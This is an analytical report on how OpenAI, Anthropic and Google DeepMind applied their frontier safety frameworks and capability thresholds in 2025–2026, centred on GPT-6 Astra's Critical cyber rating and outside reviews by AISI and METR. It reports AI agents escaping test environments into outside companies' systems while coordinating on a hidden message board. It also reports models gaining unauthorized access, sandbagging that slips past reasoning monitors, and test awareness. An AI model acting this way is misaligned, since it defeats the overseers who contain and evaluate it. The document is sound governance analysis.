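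A second independent test of the same quality would help a lot, since two passes would raise the chance to 99 per cent and two failures would lower it to 2 per cent. But tests of one model are rarely independent, because the same mistake in eliciting its abilities can spoil all of them.

When it is unclear whether a model has a capability, a policy that assumes it doesn't unless someone shows that it does leaves the public with the risk, because the model is released with ordinary safeguards. If the company has to rule the capability out instead, it pays for precautions that may prove unnecessary.

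OpenAI used both standards for Astra. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It did not announce until 1 September that it believed the model met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" is a more cautious standard than the framework's "appears likely", so OpenAI arguably began its precautions earlier than the framework required.

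In 2023, Anthropic specified tests in advance that were supposed to show when a model had reached the next level. In October 2024, it replaced them with a requirement that the company make an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or raise false alarms.

Version 3.4, from July 2026, is less demanding about the automation of AI research. A model crosses that threshold if Anthropic determines that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

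Ruling out a level gets harder as models improve, because the simplest way to do it is to show that the model fails a test. By August 2026, models scored too near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the results to be informative, according to a commentary called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk "low", though with noticeably less conviction. Outsiders can't easily check the internal evidence that has to replace such tests.

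### The evidence for Astra's Critical rating

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. It also meets the threshold if it plans and carries out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weak evidence for either condition, because the test uses known flaws. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen material about those flaws during training, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in a widely used browser component. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and generated far less text. The newer flaws make memorization a less likely explanation, but Astra was still starting from known weaknesses. It also used two undisclosed flaws during this test, which is more relevant to the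 threshold.

The expert assessments most closely matched the threshold's wording. Specialists tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and built working attacks from them.

Even this evidence doesn't quite match the text, which requires success against "many" critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI described two targets, in expert-led assessments, and relied on its holistic judgment for the rest. It could have cited the word "many" to ask for more tests and avoid the rating, and it deserves credit for not doing so. But OpenAI didn't say in either announcement what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, so readers can't tell whether the company's leadership followed the advice.

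The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, are more mixed. On challenges that involve real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on those Irregular graded Easy, 30 per cent on Medium and 39 per cent on Hard. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither model solved a challenge in the top grade, Elite. A sceptic could cite that against the Critical rating, although OpenAI's threshold doesn't refer to Irregular's grades. Both models also did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, possibly because the challenges that are harder for human experts aren't always harder for models.

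### The AI Security Institute's test

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, published a more direct test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later version of GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. AISI built it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency.

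In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete one of AISI's earlier ranges, which imitated a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger controls, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's accompanying report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), adds that the network went through a security design review. Without a planted flaw, the model has to work out its own route, which is much closer to OpenAI's second condition for Critical than finding something the examiner has hidden.

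GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, never succeeded. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeds less than about 78 per cent of the time would have less than a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all 12, so luck is unlikely to explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result. Its median cost was $168. AISI had expected the range to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

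But repeating a test doesn't correct a fault in its design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching for intruders. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That was the right choice for measuring capability, but it means the result doesn't show what someone could do with the public version. The head start and the lack of defenders are more serious problems for the rating, because they mean the target may not have been "hardened".

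Even so, AISI judged that the result supported the Critical rating for both models. The contrast with Sol also supports that judgment, if Sol had the same head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded to the result by saying that organizations must reassess their resilience now.

AISI published its verdict three months after OpenAI announced its own, and the two agreed. The case would be harder if a government tester thought a company had rated a model too low. OpenAI promises outside evaluation only if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and a suitable tester is available. Its framework doesn't oblige it to change a rating if the tester disagrees.

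### External review in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has written more detailed rules for outside review, but they seldom require one. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic has had to commission a review only when it has concluded that a model is "highly capable" and the public Risk Report is so heavily redacted that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

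GovAI called the capability condition a very high bar and concluded that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". Anthropic replies that no established organizations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and that it is treating the practice as an experiment. But the rule is also circular, because Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and an outsider who suspects that Anthropic has missed a crossing has no right to check.

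Later versions went some way towards fixing this.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change to the review of Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Made external review compulsory under the two conditions |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified how Anthropic uses internal feedback, with no new right for outsiders |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and gave it the power to approve reviewers |
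| 3.3 | 26 May | Refined when Anthropic must analyse a single model between reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Let several reviewers divide a report between them, and required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

The change in version 3.2 matters most because it lets the trust ask for a review even if Anthropic thinks no model has crossed the threshold. However, that review may be private.

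Anthropic picks the reviewers, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval. They need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and good reasons to be candid. Neither the reviewing organization nor the people who do the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

Anthropic may redact the public report for reasons that include legal concerns, trade secrets, privacy and the risk that people might misuse dangerous information. It may remove material from the reviewers' copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise its reasoning, redactions and conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

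These terms are good for reading a document, but they don't include a right to test the model or inspect its training, and Anthropic expects only to "invest some time" in answering follow-up questions. About once a year, a separate third-party review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### What METR could and could not see

METR, the non-profit that helped develop these policies, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) examined the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, using nonpublic evidence from Anthropic and its own measurements of the model. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then issued an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text, so an outside reviewer could at least get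 the company to revise its argument.

The October review dealt with misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, as their best guess. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The capability limits they relied on will probably disappear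 as the models improve, so their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal copy of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the argument was coherent but couldn't check it against the underlying records. The internal copy contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

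Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. An unused veto is still a problem, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. The veto also gave Anthropic more control than its policy permits in a full external review, where the company can restrict publication only to protect confidential information. METR expects different terms in future.

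For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive nonpublic data. Anthropic could still redact nonpublic information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the missing material. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

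METR's finding of "plausible" would count as a crossing if a company has to rule a level out, but not if someone has to show that the model has the capability. Better access gave METR a more informed opinion, but it couldn't settle which standard should apply.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for this job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules exclude relatives and partners, but not friends or people who share an office building.

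Gyges wrote in September, before METR's two autumn reviews. Both contain criticism that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence that METR can be candid about people it knows. The point about authority still stands, because Anthropic remained free to disagree with METR and carry on.

### What an outside judge would need

An outsider can settle whether a level has been reached only if they have enough access to reach a sound conclusion and the company is obliged to act on it. The access needed depends on the capability. To judge hacking ability, a tester needs the model without its safeguards, enough computing time to bring out its best performance, and a test that wasn't in its training data. Automated research is harder to test from outside, because much of the evidence is how much the models speed up the company's own work.

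Outside reviewers need raw records to assess misalignment, because a company can't summarise what it hasn't noticed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during misconfigured security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling evidence METR had requested, before METR had reviewed it. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

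Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access", in a statement that Gyges quotes. He compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If Anthropic keeps the promise, evaluators should see much more than METR did in October. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic could end the evaluators' access whenever it liked unless a law required the audit.

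Several companies can also let the same outside evaluator assess them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. A shared evaluator can compare the companies by one standard, and no single company can easily choose the most lenient evaluator.

The judge would also have to give a binding verdict before a model is released, or before risky internal use if the danger begins there. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, whether or not it is about to release a model, so a model could be on sale long before an outside reviewer comments on it. METR's November review appeared almost four months after the date of the models it assessed.

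Somebody other than the company would have to appoint the judge and protect it from dismissal, and the company couldn't veto what the judge published. The rules would also have to cover cases where the judge is unsure, which METR's experience suggests will be common. The safest default would be to treat the level as reached until the judge has ruled it out. Otherwise, the company would decide every unclear case.

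There are reasons not to give an outsider that much power. A company usually knows its own models best, and a cautious judge could delay tools that defenders need. Good testers can also misjudge the technology, as AISI did when it was surprised by how quickly models beat its hardest range. A milder rule would let a company overrule the judge only if its board approved and it published its reasons. Anthropic's board and trust must already approve any decision to proceed that depends heavily on marginal risk, and the company could extend that rule to cases where an outside reviewer thinks it has failed to notice that a model crossed a threshold.

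## What companies did when a level was reached

If capability levels work as commitments, a company whose model reaches one should take precautions that it promised in advance and might otherwise have skipped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all faced this test since early 2025. They mostly acted before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous, because they could no longer rule out that it was, and they usually had safeguards ready by release. GPT-6 Astra was a harder test, because OpenAI's framework called for the company to halt development until it had set new standards.

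### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It was concerned that the model might significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. But its policy required it to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, and it could no longer show this as clearly as it had for earlier models.

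The policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that crossed the threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that store them.

On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, and left it at ASL-2. ASL-3 required security work and computing power for the classifiers, and it led to refusals of some legitimate questions on a narrow range of topics.

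Anthropic didn't have to pause, because its safeguards were ready when Opus 4 was. The policy's designers had hoped it would work this way, since the company had known for 20 months roughly what ASL-3 would require. Because Anthropic could release its best model without breaking its word, the release didn't test its promise to pause.

### OpenAI's first High ratings

OpenAI reached High in biology and chemistry before it did in cybersecurity. In June 2025, as its models approached the threshold, it outlined the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing, according to its August 2026 notice about Astra. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, and treated it as High. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the rating a precaution.

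To meet the requirements for High, OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations automatically and prepared to ban users who kept trying. More than a year later, its High rating in biology is still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra passed the warning score on three of four tests, but that two of those tests may have become too easy to be informative. Laboratory studies could still overturn the rating. A company that wanted to avoid the expense of the safeguards could have insisted on those studies first.

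The system card also includes results from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, which tested Astra with its biology safeguards on. The model refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent. SecureBio has noted that the answers models give to requests they should have refused vary a lot in how risky they are.

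In February 2026, OpenAI gave its first High rating in cybersecurity, which also requires safeguards against misalignment, to a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI again applied the rating as a precaution, without firm proof that the model could carry out a whole attack. The safeguards combined refusals, automated checks on conversations and later investigation of suspicious activity, and OpenAI says it has strengthened them at each launch since. A watchdog group complained that releasing GPT-5.3-Codex broke California law.

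Neither High rating stopped a release, and the framework didn't require OpenAI to stop one. So these cases are decent evidence that a rating leads to extra precautions, but they don't show what OpenAI would have done if the precautions hadn't been ready in time.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. In response, it tested its models' cyber abilities more often and sped up work on safeguards. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning about each problem, reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Google took extra precautions and released it.

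A company has to do fairly little after an alert. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a 2025 comparison of the frameworks, notes that Google's response plan may include a pause if the safeguards Google has chosen in advance look insufficient.

Google probably did what it had promised, but the promise was so loose that it would have been hard to break. Outsiders can't tell how much more often Google tested its models, how much sooner it finished the safeguards, or whether it would have done the same without an alert. The burden on Google is just as hard to estimate, because outsiders can't see staff time spent on a response plan the way they can see a delayed launch or a missing feature.

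An early alert is still useful, because capabilities can advance quickly. OpenAI first rated a model High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and by August it could not rule out Critical. A company that starts work on safeguards only when a model reaches a level may have less than six months before it needs safeguards for the next level.

### Astra, from the July break-in to the September release

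OpenAI was slowing some of its work before it had any concerns about Astra's rating. In July 2026, OpenAI models other than Astra broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been collaborating for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about.

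OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so a model that is good at hacking may practise with real tools before anyone has finished testing it.

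Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news on 7 August that OpenAI's Astra model might be Critical. OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also promised to let government agencies and AI safety organizations test Astra. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay the release. The article also quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who told a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

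Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* but asks whether the caution came too late. OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks. The safeguards had been deliberately lowered, but the escapes still showed that OpenAI was struggling to contain models weaker than Astra.

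On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. A "significant number" of Astra workloads were also waiting to move into more secure environments, with priority given to safety and alignment work. Other Astra training and testing continued because it already met the requirements. Under the new monitoring system, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

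OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first notice, with the most advanced cyber functions restricted. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and then, over several days, to paying users.

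OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing being monitored. If a training run cost $100 million, and $60 million of that was spent running the model through monitored tasks, monitoring would add $12 million. Forlini also gives an estimate of $4 million to $15 million, but this covers the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in and excludes the cost of the pause.

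Customers also faced interruptions and delays. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that the safeguards could wrongly interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through a business's own software would stop. OpenAI also gave paying ChatGPT users extra resets of their usage limits for each day they waited for Astra, although problems with the launch caused some of that delay.

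### What the break-in caused and what the rating caused

In its own accounts, OpenAI credits its framework with only some of the steps it took that summer.

| Step | When | Cause, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models from running code or using internet tools on research computers | Immediately after the July break-in | The break-in |
| Halted some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | After the break-in | The break-in |
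| Isolated research systems better and monitored more of the training that uses tools | July and August | Both, starting with the break-in |
| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools | From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Held back the largest training run | Until 28 August | Both, in unknown proportions |
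| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | From 3 September | The Critical rating |

OpenAI halted training for two weeks mainly because of the break-in rather than Astra's test results, and a company with no capability levels might well have done the same. OpenAI's August post mentioned the halt after describing both the break-in and the test results, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in September OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the break-in to harden its systems. The September account is more specific and fits the dates better, because OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra only on 6 August.

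OpenAI may also have had reasons to slow down that were unrelated to either event. Several senior safety staff had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. He still considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

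The rating did have effects of its own. In September, OpenAI released two less capable models from the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and treated both as High in cybersecurity. It gave them the same safeguards as the previous generation, while Astra got stricter security during development and a new system that monitors the model for unauthorized actions. OpenAI might have treated its most capable model more carefully anyway, but the difference in safeguards matches the difference between the High and Critical ratings.

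For ordinary users, though, the Critical rating changed less than its name suggests. In tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. OpenAI was therefore blocking nearly all of this work before it rated a model Critical. Users in its trusted programme for defenders could get Astra to complete 92 per cent of the tasks. That programme existed before the Critical rating, but at first OpenAI let only a small group use Astra for advanced security work.

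### Whether OpenAI had to halt development

If a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" under its framework until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework separately requires Critical models to have safeguards in place during development that sufficiently minimize the risk.

People outside OpenAI have read these duties differently. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* described Critical as triggering a pause in development, and Forlini wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required" by the framework. A reader who relied on Axios would think OpenAI had done what it promised, even though Forlini's account might lead someone to expect that all Astra work had stopped.

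The case that OpenAI complied rests partly on the word "until", which sets no minimum length for a halt. A company that has its standard ready on the day a model reaches Critical doesn't have to stop at all. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical on 7 August. When it did so on 1 September, it had already tightened its controls and judged the safeguards sufficient. The rule about safeguards during development also supports OpenAI, because that rule would be pointless if all development of Critical models had to stop for good. The framework lists the halt in a column headed "guidelines", which gives OpenAI some room for judgment.

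The argument that OpenAI broke its promise starts with the fact that some Astra training and testing continued in August, in the weeks after the break-in, while the company was still defining its stronger security requirements. If the duty applied from 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped that work until it had finished writing those requirements. Letting the duty begin only with a formal rating is also risky, because a company could then avoid a halt by taking longer to reach its verdict. The framework calls for "extreme caution" with models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, yet OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it announced the rating.

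OpenAI has also not published anything that clearly counts as a Critical standard. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but didn't. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay from May 2026, had already criticized the framework for never defining what would meet the Critical standard. In August OpenAI described the controls it was adding, such as stronger isolation and continuous security testing. In September it said the safeguards had to prevent attackers from misusing Astra and contain harmful actions by the model itself. Neither post explains how well a safeguard has to work to pass.

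OpenAI's defence is stronger on the duty to protect development than on the duty to halt it. Pausing only the work that fell short of the new controls is a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it is a strained reading of "halt further development" if the standard for development security was still unfinished. OpenAI's best defence is that the standard was ready by 7 August and only moving the workloads took longer. That may be true, but its announcements don't give the date it settled the standard.

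Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Four days before OpenAI's August post, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models didn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards it described. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about OpenAI's decision. She argued that companies should get enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, and that no fixed delay would ensure this. Her argument supports the way OpenAI wrote its rule, but it depends on someone being able to see what that standard is.

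Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with the Critical rating but doubted that the pauses would matter much. In a review of Astra's system card, he pointed out that OpenAI had been training a new, stronger internal model since 28 August, the day it restarted the large run. Within eight days, 10,000 agents built on that model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. He argued that nobody could have known so soon whether a model that new was aligned. If OpenAI can move a generation ahead in days, it loses little progress by waiting a few weeks, and the danger inside the company may return before the public has tried the previous model.

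### Whether the safeguards were good enough

A company can keep its promise to install safeguards and still install weak ones. OpenAI's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests. In one, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

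Mowshowitz found the perfect score of zero alarming, because a model might behave perfectly when it recognizes a trap. In simulations of ordinary coding work at OpenAI, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in about 9 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes the perfect score weaker evidence than it looks, although it doesn't show that Astra behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it.

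Monitoring is supposed to catch whatever alignment training misses, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test on purpose and to hide this. On one set of questions, a monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. AISI also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but it had little time and didn't test whether the model could actually do so.

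OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in this way unless someone tells it to, so the safeguards may still be adequate. The company deserves credit for publishing results that count against its product. But without a published Critical standard, readers can't tell whether these results met an existing standard or whether OpenAI set the standard after seeing them.

### What a company would have to publish

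To check whether a company has kept its promise, outsiders would first need its standard, with pass marks and a date showing that the company wrote it before seeing the results. In one test of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. But someone who made twenty independent attempts like those in the test would have about an 83 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other safeguards behind the refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether 91.5 per cent is enough without a standard for the whole system.

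As an example of a specific promise about automated AI research, *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* proposes halting development once a model has an even chance of finishing tasks that take a skilled person two months. The essay describes the two-month figure as somewhat arbitrary, but anyone with the test results could see whether a model had reached that threshold.

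Outsiders would also need a dated record showing when staff first thought a model was likely to reach the level, what the safety advisers recommended, and what the leadership decided and why. OpenAI published the dates of its notice and its final rating, but not the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

The company should also keep a log of the work it paused. "A significant number" of workloads could mean a tenth of Astra research or nearly all of it. The log could give the share of computing power affected, the dates each kind of work stopped and restarted, and the requirement it had to meet before restarting. It should also give the reason for each pause, so that readers could tell pauses caused by a rating from those caused by an accident. Google could publish the same information about its response plans, including the date it finished each one.

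Some of the evidence has to stay private. OpenAI released only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report because the full version contains details that might help attackers. Four private firms tried to find jailbreaks in Astra and found no serious ones, but OpenAI decided what counted as serious and reported the result. A company could instead give the full report to an outside reviewer, who would publish a verdict on each safeguard without describing its weaknesses.

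Publishing dates and pass marks would help an attacker very little. It would let anyone count the days between 7 August and the day OpenAI finished its Critical standard, and check how much Astra training went ahead in between.

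## Whether incentives move the thresholds

A company that writes its own safety threshold can keep it, break it, change the rule, or test so lightly that it never learns a model has crossed the threshold. A rough calculation shows when each choice is in the company's interest, and Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their frameworks often enough for us to compare the calculation with what they did.

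### When it pays to declare

Suppose a company's new model is over a capability threshold. Saying so would cost the company $600 million: $100 million for safeguards, $200 million in sales lost during the delay, and $300 million in business lost permanently to a rival.

If the company goes ahead without the safeguards, it avoids those costs but runs a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost it $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. It also risks its reputation. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that outsiders find out the model was over the threshold. If they did, a company that had known and kept quiet would lose $1 billion in trust and business, while one that had never tested properly could plead an honest mistake and lose only $400 million. A company that openly rewrote the rule instead would certainly face criticism, but that might cost it just $150 million.

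| Choice (costs in millions of dollars) | Safeguards, delay and lost customers | Expected harm to the company | Expected loss of reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare and comply | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Find out and conceal | 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Test less | 0 | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| Rewrite the rule | 0 | 200 | 150 | 350 |

With these invented figures, testing less costs the least and declaring costs the most. Rewriting becomes the cheapest choice if one edit covers two models, because the criticism then costs $75 million per model.

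Outside scrutiny deters concealment much more easily than weak testing. A company no longer gains from concealment once the chance of discovery passes 40 per cent. But it does better by testing less than by declaring that a model has reached a threshold, unless discovery is certain, in which case it does equally well either way. Scrutiny of the model does not affect a company that has already changed the rule.

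Preparation matters more. If the safeguards are ready when the model is, the release isn't delayed and few customers leave, so declaring that the model has reached the threshold costs about $100 million and is the best option. Anthropic was in roughly that position when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. If the safeguards aren't ready but every rival has to wait too, the cost of declaring falls to $300 million, because customers can't switch to a company that releases sooner.

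The table counts only the harm that the company would suffer. If the disaster would cost the world $500 billion, a 1 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of $5 billion. Leaders who counted even a tenth of that loss would add $500 million to each of the last three rows, and they would declare. So companies won't necessarily cheat under this model. The model predicts that pressure will be greatest on expensive duties that are about to apply, and that a company that gives in will loosen those duties shortly before it has to meet them.

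According to GovAI, Anthropic justified version 3.0 of its policy partly by saying that the old version discouraged it from declaring that its models had reached higher thresholds, since doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause.

### Anthropic's edits in 2024 and 2025

The October 2024 revision loosened some requirements and tightened others. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one field to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required. The new version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin.

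In both cases, Anthropic responded to missing a requirement by relaxing it. Its reasons were respectable. It said the three-month interval pushed teams to test often instead of well, and that nobody could yet predict exactly how large a margin should be. The three-day delay was also trivial.

The same revision turned the threshold for self-replication into a checkpoint. A model that reached it would prompt more tests and faster preparation, but would no longer move to ASL-3 automatically. But Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research and required itself to show that each model was far enough from the thresholds. The incentive model doesn't explain this requirement well, because the requirement made stronger safeguards more likely. Seven months later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of it.

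In version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state to develop weapons. It also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, arguing that capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That promise would have required ASL-4 tests by the time Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, and it released one less than eight weeks after the change. The new thresholds partly served the same purpose as those tests, since they marked where ASL-3 would no longer be enough.

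The change that best fits the model is Anthropic's 14 May 2025 amendment to a footnote listing the attackers its ASL-3 security didn't have to stop. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. The amended version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

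Anthropic argued that the main danger from ASL-3 models was that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded one. It said this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable in October 2024, when Anthropic last revised the standard, because it doesn't depend on new evidence about the threat. Engineers may have noticed the problem only when they tried to meet the standard, which is often how people discover that a rule is badly written, or that it is expensive to follow.

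### What version 3.0 changed

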